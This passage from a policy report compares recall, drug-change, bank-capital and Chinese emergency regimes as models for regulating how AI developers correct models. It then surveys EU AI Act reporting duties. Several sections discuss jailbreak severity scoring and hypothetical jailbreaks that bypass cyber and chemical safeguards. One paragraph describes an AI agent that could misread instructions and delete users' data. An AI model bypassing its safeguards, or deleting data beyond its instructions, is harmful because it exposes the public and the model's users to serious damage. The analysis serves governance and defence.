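If a company refuses to act, the FDA can order it to, but only if the agency finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. Before issuing the order, the FDA must give the company a chance to consult, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA's Present Authority To Require Post-Market Corrective Action*, so the duty to consult here falls on the regulator.

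The FDA's first order requires the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company gets the opportunity for a hearing only after this order, and the FDA can then cancel the order or expand it into a recall. If the company doesn't ask for a hearing or a review, the FDA's *Mandatory recall order* rule gives the agency 15 working days to expand the order. Acting before the hearing protects patients during the dispute, but the company loses sales even if it turns out to be right.

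Congress also recognised that a recall can itself harm patients. The FDA cannot use this power to take devices from individual patients, though the order must provide for warning them. It also cannot make hospitals give up a device if removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it in use. An AI law could protect hospitals that depend on a model in the same way.

The FDA has had the power to order recalls since 1990 and has used it four times, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. It last did so in 1992. All 3,934 recalls in the GAO's count were voluntary, although the FDA identified the problem in 145 of them and formally requested one other.

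One explanation is that companies recall dangerous devices because they know the FDA could force them to. Another is that the FDA finds this power too cumbersome to use and accepts slower or weaker fixes. The count alone does not show which is right, but the GAO describes two cases that fit the second explanation better.

In 2023 an FDA inspector learned that a blanket for warming hypothermia patients had burned some of them, and that the manufacturer had not reported the burns. The FDA sent the company a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December.

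The other case involved a silicone breathing tube that could block patients' airways. The manufacturer acted quickly in 2022, issuing a safety notice two days after the FDA wrote to health care providers about the problem, and the FDA put the recall in class I. But this first fix was too weak, and the manufacturer did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after 77 complaints that included brain injuries and deaths.

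### The Philips breathing machines

The largest recent test of these powers began in June 2021, when Philips Respironics recalled millions of breathing machines. Most were CPAP machines, which keep a sleeping person's airway open by blowing air through a mask, and some were ventilators. The foam that muffled the machines' noise could break down, and patients might then inhale particles or harmful gases. The recall eventually covered more than 15 million devices, according to *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry*, an article from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank.

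Stopping treatment was risky for many of these patients. Philips told people on life-sustaining ventilators to keep using them until they had spoken to a doctor. It initially told CPAP users to stop, but untreated sleep apnoea is also dangerous, and other manufacturers could not make enough machines to replace the recalled ones. Some patients waited more than a year for a replacement. Doctors had to weigh an uncertain risk from the foam against the known risk of going without treatment.

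Philips also had to recall repaired ventilators in late 2022. It had replaced the foam in some machines with a silicone version, then found that the new foam could come loose and block the flow of air.

Many patients also did not know about the recall. Philips sold most machines through equipment suppliers, so it often had no addresses for the people using them. In March 2022, nine months after the recall began, the FDA decided that the company's notices had been inadequate and ordered it to notify patients, suppliers and doctors within 45 days. In May the agency proposed a further order that would have required Philips to submit a plan to repair or replace the machines or refund their owners. Philips instead agreed to a court order, which a federal judge approved in April 2024. The order restricted sales of new machines in the United States until the company met a list of safety requirements.

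These orders came under different powers from the one for mandatory recalls, so Philips is not among the four cases since 1990. They show that a regulator may have to force a company to improve a voluntary fix. A duty to consult might have helped, because a regulator reading the plan in June 2021 could have asked how Philips would reach people who had bought from a supplier. However, consultation could not have produced the missing addresses or replacement machines.

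The longest delay came before the recall, so consultation would not have shortened it. MedTech Dive's *6 ways the FDA can improve medical device recalls* describes an FDA inspection that found Philips was holding thousands of reports of problems with the machines. Companies must normally submit such reports within 30 days, but Philips submitted several years late. A duty to consult begins only when a company proposes a fix, so it depends on earlier duties to report problems and on inspectors who check that companies comply.

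By January 2024 the FDA had received 561 reports of deaths that people associated with the machines. Anyone can submit a report, and a report does not establish that the machine caused the death. Publicity about a recall also encourages people to report. The number is therefore a poor guide to how many people, if any, the foam killed.

An AI developer could reach its direct users more easily, because it can show them a message on screen. But it would have the same trouble as Philips in reaching people who use its model through another company's product. A patient whose clinic uses a scheduling assistant may not know which model runs it, and the developer will not know about the patient.

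### Sorting changes to medicines by risk

The US drug regulation 21 CFR 314.70 sets different waiting times for different kinds of change to an approved drug, its production or its label. The manufacturer has to work out which of four categories a change belongs to.

| Type of change | When the company may sell the changed drug | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | After the FDA approves the change | A new formulation |
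| Moderate, with a wait | 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless it objects | A new container that does not affect the drug's quality |
| Moderate, immediate | As soon as the FDA receives the application | A stronger safety warning |
| Minor | At once, with a description in the next annual report | Less of an ingredient that only adds colour |

A change's category depends mainly on how likely it is to affect the drug's quality in ways that matter for safety or effectiveness. The 30-day category falls between a duty to consult and a requirement for prior consent. The company can go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA tells it within that time that the change needs approval. The company therefore knows the longest it will have to wait, and the FDA can focus on the changes that worry it.

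Whether a change needs prior approval depends on its direction as well as its size. A company with new information about a danger can add or strengthen a warning immediately, though the FDA reviews the change later and can reject it. The company generally needs approval before it removes a warning.

The same approach would suit AI better than the nuclear test, which relies on calculated accident frequencies. A developer could tighten a filter or lower a usage limit at once and tell the regulator the same day, but would have to wait before loosening the filter. Some changes would be harder to classify. Retraining a model to refuse questions about toxic chemicals is meant to make it safer, but could also make it refuse a poison control centre or weaken another safeguard. Such retraining would probably belong in the category with a 30-day wait, unless the developer could show that it was urgent.

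### Liability for waiting

A company's freedom to act immediately can also make it liable for failing to act, as the US Supreme Court found in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic in 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant tried to inject Phenergan, a nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned about the danger of injecting the drug into an artery but did not tell staff to avoid direct injection into a vein. Levine sued, arguing that it should have, and a jury awarded her $7.4 million.

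Wyeth argued that it could not be liable under state law because the FDA had approved the label. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that the company remained responsible for its label even after approval. The FDA's rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting for approval, and Wyeth had not produced clear evidence that the agency would have rejected a stronger one.

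Two years later the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs in *PLIVA v. Mensing*. Generic manufacturers must use the same label as the brand-name drug, so they could not strengthen a warning on their own. They could have asked the FDA for help, but the Court held, five to four, that this was not enough to make them liable. Patients who had taken chemically equivalent drugs could therefore sue the manufacturer only if it had not needed the FDA's permission to act.

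Both cases depended on conflicts between federal and state law, so they would not directly settle a claim against an AI developer. But they suggest that if a developer needs permission to restrict a dangerous model, it may be able to blame the regulator for any harm that happens while it waits. A duty to consult with a clear emergency exception would weaken that defence, because the developer could have acted without waiting. Lawmakers could also state explicitly that consulting the regulator does not protect a company from liability.

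### Approving future changes in advance

Manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices may want to retrain the software regularly, which the older rules were not designed for. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness usually needs a new application to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can later make any change the plan covers without applying again.

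The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second describes how it will make and test them, including what data it will use, what results the new version must achieve and how it will release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

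One of the FDA's examples concerns software that monitors hospital patients and raises an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. The manufacturer can release the new version under the plan only if it passes the agreed tests. If the manufacturer discovers that the software can also predict emergencies and wants to advertise this, it must submit a new application, because the plan does not cover that use.

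Drug makers already had a similar option. They can ask the FDA to approve a protocol for testing a particular kind of manufacturing change, which may later let them make the change with a shorter wait or none. Device makers have been slow to adopt the newer plans. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, and only a minority of them had one.

Europe may adopt the idea. Under the Commission's proposed reform, certification bodies, the private organisations that approve most higher-risk devices in the EU, would sort changes into three groups. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) explains that manufacturers could make some changes without prior notification and some without prior approval, but would need approval for the rest. A manufacturer and its certification body could also agree on a plan that allows specific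 changes without notification, according to *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Developers of frontier models could write such plans for their narrower safeguards. A plan might let a developer retrain its output filter whenever it finds a new jailbreak, if the new filter blocks the attack and refuses no more than an agreed share of legitimate requests. The regulator and developer would settle these conditions once, in advance, and the developer could then update the filter daily if needed.

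A plan for retraining the model itself would be much harder to write. The hospital monitor does one task, and its manufacturer can measure how well it works by counting missed emergencies and false alarms. A general-purpose model does too many tasks for a few measures to cover, so a retrained version could pass every agreed test and still be worse at something else. Until tests improve, a regulator could reasonably approve plans for filters, usage limits and rollbacks in advance but ask to see the test results each time a developer retrains the model.

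## Could the seriousness of an AI incident trigger set steps, as falling capital does for banks?

A severity grade could trigger set steps for AI, but the grades proposed so far would be less reliable than the capital ratios used for banks, and even those ratios often fall too late. Under US law, the treatment of a weak bank depends on its capital, and the regulator must act once capital drops below fixed levels. The FDA, by contrast, usually grades a device recall weeks after the recall begins. The closest equivalents for AI are the scale Anthropic proposed in 2026 for grading jailbreaks and China's graded system for handling emergencies.

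### The capital categories

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) describes it mainly as protection, because losses use up the owners' money before they reach depositors.

Congress created the scheme, called prompt corrective action, in December 1991. During the 1980s, regulators had let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open. Many of these associations took bigger risks in the hope of recovering, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Under section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code, regulators must resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss" to the Deposit Insurance Fund. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses this fund to repay insured depositors when a bank fails.

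The law sorts banks into five categories. These are the thresholds for national banks in July 2026, from the eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
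| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The first three measures compare capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which cash has a weight of zero and a typical business loan has a weight of 100%. Common equity tier 1 is mostly ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital adds some long-term debt and reserves against bad loans. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with total unweighted assets.

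A bank that fails any one measure drops out of the top two categories and becomes undercapitalised. The largest banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio. Qualifying community banks can instead use a single leverage ratio, and according to the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, a bank that exceeds the required ratio counts as well capitalised. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* lowered that requirement from 9 to 8 percent.

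### One bank's fall through the stages

Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets, or $800 million after risk weighting, and both totals stay the same because new lending replaces the loans it writes off. All its capital is common equity. It starts with $90 million in capital, or 11.25 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and is well capitalised.

A slump in office rents then costs the bank $20 million. Its ratio falls to 8.75 percent, which makes it adequately capitalised. It now needs permission to take deposits through brokers, but little else changes. Like any bank, it must not pay its owners a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised.

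The bank loses another $12 million, and its ratio falls to 7.25 percent. It is now undercapitalised because it has failed the total capital test, although it still meets the other three minimums. It generally has 45 days to send the regulator a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to decide whether to accept the plan. If the bank has a parent company, the parent must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets.

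At this stage, the bank generally needs the regulator to accept its plan before it can grow, open branches, buy other companies or start new lines of business. The regulator must also monitor the bank closely, and may impose any of the tougher measures from the next stage if it considers them necessary.

The bank loses another $14 million, which leaves it with $44 million, or 5.5 percent, and it becomes significantly undercapitalised. The regulator must now choose at least one measure from a list. It can make the bank sell new shares, merge, shrink, give up risky activities or replace its management. The regulator must also restrict the interest rates the bank pays and its dealings with affiliated companies, unless it decides that doing so would not help. Senior executives cannot receive bonuses or pay rises without the regulator's approval. A bank that fails to submit an acceptable plan,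 or to carry it out, gets the same treatment even if its capital has not fallen this far.

Finally, the bank loses another $26 million. Its remaining $18 million of capital is 1.8 percent of total assets, so the bank is critically undercapitalised. Within 90 days, the regulator must put the bank into receivership, in which the FDIC takes over and sells it or winds it up, or conservatorship, in which the FDIC runs it for a time.

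The regulator can try something else only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why the alternative would work better. That decision expires within 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank's capital is still critically low on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that is recovering and that the heads of both agencies certify as viable.

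The bank's books still show $18 million in capital when it closes, so in theory every depositor gets their money back. But if its assets sell for 5 percent less than their book value, the bank will be $32 million short, and the insurance fund will probably have to cover much of that.

### Why capital falls too late

The 2008 financial crisis tested the scheme on hundreds of banks. A 2011 GAO review found that the scheme had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. Every bank that went through the stages because of low capital and then failed cost the fund money. These losses were similar, as a share of assets, to those from failed banks that had not gone through the stages.

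The GAO's main explanation was that capital is a late signal. A bank can make reckless loans for years and report healthy profits until borrowers stop paying. Regulators had often noticed such problems well before capital fell, but were inconsistent about when and how firmly they acted. The GAO recommended that they consider extra triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans or its dependence on one industry.

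The comparison of losses leaves out banks that raised capital and survived, and nobody knows how much longer regulators would have kept the banks that failed open without the scheme. The comparison therefore does not show that the scheme was useless. Most of the regulators and other experts the GAO consulted thought the scheme encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

Silicon Valley Bank never entered the lower stages. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, and its entire equity was about $16 billion. The rules let it leave those losses out of its capital, so it still counted as well capitalised. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion from selling other bonds. Depositors withdrew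 $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the morning after that. The FDIC first estimated the cost to the fund at $20 billion.

Regulators have since proposed to correct part of this weakness. RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal that would make two groups of large banks, one of which had included Silicon Valley Bank, count most "accumulated other comprehensive income" in their capital. This includes unrealised losses on bonds that a bank might sell, but not on bonds it plans to hold to maturity. The proposal would therefore have left out most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses.

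### The case for fixed triggers

Late triggers may still be better than none, because regulators have reasons to wait. A regulator that closes a bank is blamed immediately, while one that waits may find that the bank recovers. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, often cited against the capital triggers, also shows what happens when action depends on judgement. Federal Reserve supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses and had 31 unresolved findings against it when it failed, but they had not forced it to change course in time.

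Regulators can already look beyond capital. The OCC may treat a bank as one category lower if the bank is in an unsafe condition or has not corrected a poor rating for its loans, management, earnings or access to cash. The OCC must first give the bank notice and an opportunity for a hearing. But it does not have to use this power, and it cannot use it to move a bank into the lowest category, where the 90-day rule applies. Congress has not added mandatory triggers of the kind the GAO suggested. It last amended the section in 2010, according to the history in Counsel Stack's *Prompt corrective action*.

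An AI regulator would feel the same pressure to wait. Withdrawing a popular model would anger its users at once, and nobody could be sure afterwards that it had prevented a disaster. The FAA faced a similar choice in December 2018, when it let the 737 MAX keep flying despite its own estimate of the risk. A rule requiring the FAA to ground aircraft above a certain estimated risk would have taken that choice away from officials, provided they estimated the risk honestly.

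The 90-day rule may be the most useful part of the scheme to copy, though an AI regulator would need a limit of hours or days. The regulator could still leave a dangerous model in service, but it would have to give its reasons in writing, get another agency to agree, and decide again when that decision expired.

### What could replace capital for AI?

The simplest trigger for AI would be harm, such as the number of deaths or the money lost. AI laws already base deadlines for reporting incidents on harm. But harm, like capital, is a late trigger for corrective action, because the regulator would act after much of the damage had occurred.

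Developers more often rely on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual approach in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A company decides which capabilities would be dangerous, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards if a model could otherwise enable serious harm. The Forum concedes that setting the thresholds and measuring models against them can be difficult.

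These thresholds also suit release decisions better than emergencies after release. In the hypothetical Friday evening case, the model has the same capabilities as it had on Thursday, but the developer has learned that people can bypass a safeguard and reach one of them. A trigger for corrective action therefore needs to be based on how badly the safeguard has failed.

### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

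Anthropic proposed such a measure on 30 June 2026, as the dispute that had taken Fable 5 offline was ending. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), there was no agreed standard for governments to decide when to act on a jailbreak, or for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme giving selected organisations access to Mythos 5 for cyber defence.

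In early July Anthropic published a fuller draft, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It uses four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
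- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scorer adds the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless example of a kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

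In November, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own framework, the closest thing to a revision. It has four similar criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write the Forum's version. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

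Suppose specialists with privileged access to a hosted model spend four months getting it to find one unknown and very dangerous flaw in software that most hospitals use. No other available tool can find the flaw. The model performs as well on this task as it would without safeguards, but an expert has to guide it throughout. The specialists tell only the developer.

| Criterion | Reason for the score | July draft | November version |
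|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level result with severe consequences | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | An expert must guide the model | Low | 0 |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work and remains confidential | 0 | 0 |

The total is low for a finding that could help a criminal shut down hospitals. Anthropic's draft lets the scorer raise the level above the one set by the total, but not lower it. One listed reason for raising it is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The final level in this case would depend mostly on the scorer's judgement.

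The level can also change while the model stays the same. If somebody posted the technique online, its discoverability would rise from zero to the maximum. Once ordinary security scanners could detect the flaw, capability gain would fall to zero and the finding would become CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same result today would score nothing because every scanner detects the flaw.

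So far, the framework has levels like the bank categories but no mandatory steps. In the June outline, Anthropic committed to a specific response only for the most severe class of jailbreak, where it would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. A regulator that wanted a staged response would have to add steps for the other levels, such as a deadline for adding a filter at one level and withdrawal of the affected feature at the next.

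### China's graded emergencies

China already has a general system for emergencies and is extending it to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of them, containing the harm and rescuing people, and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as dangers that need monitoring and prevention.

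In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. They divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and list measures for companies to take in each of four phases. Companies do not have to follow the guidelines, though Chinese guidance of this kind sometimes becomes mandatory later.

In the wider emergency system, severity also helps determine who takes charge. County authorities normally lead the response to an ordinary emergency, city authorities to a larger one, and provincial authorities to the two most serious levels. American bank law keeps the same regulator in charge as a bank's capital falls, but changes what the regulator must do. An AI law could combine the two approaches. The developer would handle a minor jailbreak alone, consult the regulator about a more serious one,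 and face an order at the highest level.

Zhang and colleagues think China's system is underdeveloped in the first two phases. They want regulators to require developers to write frontier safety policies, which set capability thresholds and commit the developer to specific safeguards at each. If tests showed that a model was close to a threshold, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards even if no incident had occurred. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already works roughly this way. A model that reaches a "yellow line" needs more oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on its development or release.

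### Early grades are easier to dispute

A jailbreak score can give much earlier warning than a fall in a bank's capital, because a developer can grade a technique on the day someone reports it, before anyone has used it. But the score depends on a report, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak will not report it. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A regulator that waited for evidence like that would act only after serious harm had begun.

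China's most serious grades may also be triggered late. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an incident likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the top level of China's plan for natural disasters. The capability thresholds they propose would give earlier warning, much as the GAO's extra triggers would for banks, but they depend on developers running the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey that found only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

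According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft prefers to judge severity by consequences, such as whether an attacker gained unauthorised access. People can usually agree on consequences more easily than on what a technique might make possible, but they can't judge severity this way until the consequences occur.

Disputes over potential harm are already common. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he says that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

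Even a shared method may not settle such arguments, because reasonable methods can disagree. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a jailbreak a score out of 10 using this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × fidelity of the answers)

This formula gives a score of 6.95 to a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and gives answers with 80 percent fidelity. It rates a technique as more serious the more companies' models it works on, whereas Anthropic's may rate it as less serious, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from one more model.

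Anthropic's method is the better of the two for deciding whether to restrict a particular model, since restricting it achieves little if attackers can switch to another. But it is a poor measure of the overall danger. If every new model were better at cyberattacks than the last and equally easy to jailbreak, each jailbreak could score low relative to the others even as attackers became more capable. The Forum's framework also uses a baseline that rises as models improve, although the Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero is not necessarily harmless.

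A regulator could reduce the delay from these disputes by acting on the highest credible score at first and lowering it later if the evidence supported it. For restrictions that are easy to reverse, this would usually do less harm than waiting for everyone to agree.

### Who does the scoring

Banks also calculate their own ratios, and a bank in trouble can delay admitting that its loans have gone bad, so examiners visit and check its books. Nobody has an equivalent duty to check a developer's jailbreak scores. A developer that wanted a low score could pick a generous list of rival tools for comparison, or decide that a technique needs more skill than it does. Anthropic's rule that the final level can only go up does not protect against a low starting score.

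Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* raises the related concern that one company is trying to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic's tests had found that weaker models could match the finding behind the June dispute, so that finding would score low on Anthropic's criteria. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor, though it admitted that its evidence was limited. The criteria may be sound, but a regulator could not rely on them without running its own tests.

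Outside testers could provide some of those checks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes running the same attacks under the same conditions against four frontier models. Its testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. Such a test measures the overall strength of a model's safeguards, so a regulator could use it to decide whose scores to check first, but it would not grade a new finding at short notice.

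A company that sets its own trigger can also remove it. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic argued that no company could solve this problem alone. The policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worried that abandoning fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises too gradually for anyone to react. Bank regulators can also change most of their thresholds, but Congress bars them from setting the lowest one below 2 percent of assets.

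In China the government would do more of the scoring, which creates other conflicts of interest. It regulates AI companies but also invests in them and buys their products. Local officials may also prefer a low score if a higher one would bring in their superiors.

### Incidents without an attacker

Anthropic's scale cannot grade an incident in which nobody jailbroke the model. In early 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate other software. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The danger came from ordinary use, so the scale's four criteria would not apply.

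China's system could handle such a case more easily because TC260 took its ten categories from a cybersecurity incident standard that covers equipment failures as well as attacks. Its grades can therefore cover an accident, though someone still has to decide how serious it is.

Anthropic's draft scale would not cover the Friday evening case either, because it deals only with cyberattacks and that jailbreak concerns toxic chemicals. Chemical and biological risks would need their own criteria, and accidents would need a measure based on what the AI system did and how many users had the same version. Under bank law, a bank that fails any one measure moves down a category, and the measures are not combined into one score. An AI law could likewise let any one of several triggers start the response.

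## What must developers already tell or ask a regulator under AI law?

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York require developers to report certain incidents to a regulator, but none requires them to consult one before correcting a model. Only the EU law lets a regulator require a company to withdraw a model. The European Commission raised that possibility publicly in September 2026, but by early December it had gone no further than asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information.

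### The EU AI Act's two tracks

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, including AI used in hiring, lending and medical devices. National regulators supervise most high-risk systems.

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models.

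### High-risk systems

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and discovers that the latest version marks down people who have taken parental leave. If the company has reason to believe that this high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, then under Article 20 it must immediately repair, disable, withdraw or recall the software, and must tell the employers who use it. If the fault also puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the company must investigate the causes and inform the national regulator of the fault and of "any relevant corrective action taken". This wording implies that the company acts first and reports afterwards.

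Article 73 requires a report on any serious incident. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the company has up to 15 days to report in most cases, 10 days after a death, and two days for critical infrastructure disruption or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people in several countries. The regulator must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

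Article 73(6) is the closest the Act comes to making a company ask before it acts. The company must investigate the incident without delay, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause "prior to informing the competent authorities". It doesn't need their consent or have to wait for a reply, so it could start work as soon as it has informed them. The same paragraph lists corrective action as part of the investigation, so the company probably also has to inform the authorities before making a repair that overwrites the faulty version.

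The EU's medical device rules and the AI Act protect evidence in almost the same words, but only the medical device rules call for an advance report and a draft safety notice.

However, a repair that counts as a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the company carries out this assessment itself. Changes the company planned and described at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, an exemption similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

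Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national regulator with good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the regulator must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the regulator can ban or recall the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then generally have three months to object. If none does, the other member states must restrict the system too.

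Before ordering anything, the regulator must give the company at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent. The duty to consult falls on the regulator, as it does with the FDA's recall orders.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law affects the three articles differently (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

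The omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 20. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the omnibus did not change that chapter's starting date, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. It is therefore hard to see who could be required to report under Article 73 before December 2027, although the omnibus does not address the question directly.

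Article 79 has also applied since August 2026. Regulators can already use it because it covers any AI system that presents a risk, such as one that breaks the Act's ban on harmful manipulation.

The omnibus also gives companies a reason to avoid significant redesigns of older high-risk systems, even ones that would improve safety. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will mostly stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that redesigns an old system to make it safer could therefore bring it under the full rules, while a competitor's similar, unchanged system could stay exempt.

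More importantly for frontier developers, the AI Office now has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would normally include a developer's own chatbot. It has a national regulator's powers over these systems, including the powers in Article 79. If a company ignores an order, the AI Office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The Commission can therefore act against a chatbot as a system or against the model inside it. Until the high-risk rules apply, though, it has fewer possible breaches to act on when it treats the chatbot as a system.

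### Reporting incidents with models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the omnibus did not postpone it. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with "possible corrective measures to address them", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Because the report includes "possible" measures, the AI Office may hear about a fix before the developer makes it. The Office could then comment, but the developer has no duty to wait for its comments or consider them.

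The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models. Developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The Act does not define how long "undue delay" is, but the voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply, sets deadlines. These run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. According to Euronews (2026), most leading Western developers have signed the Code, but Meta has not.

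| Incident | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The first report can be brief. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover what the developer has done or intends to do, and anything it recommends the authorities do.

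Signatories also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if that is necessary to keep its risks acceptable. They make that judgement themselves.

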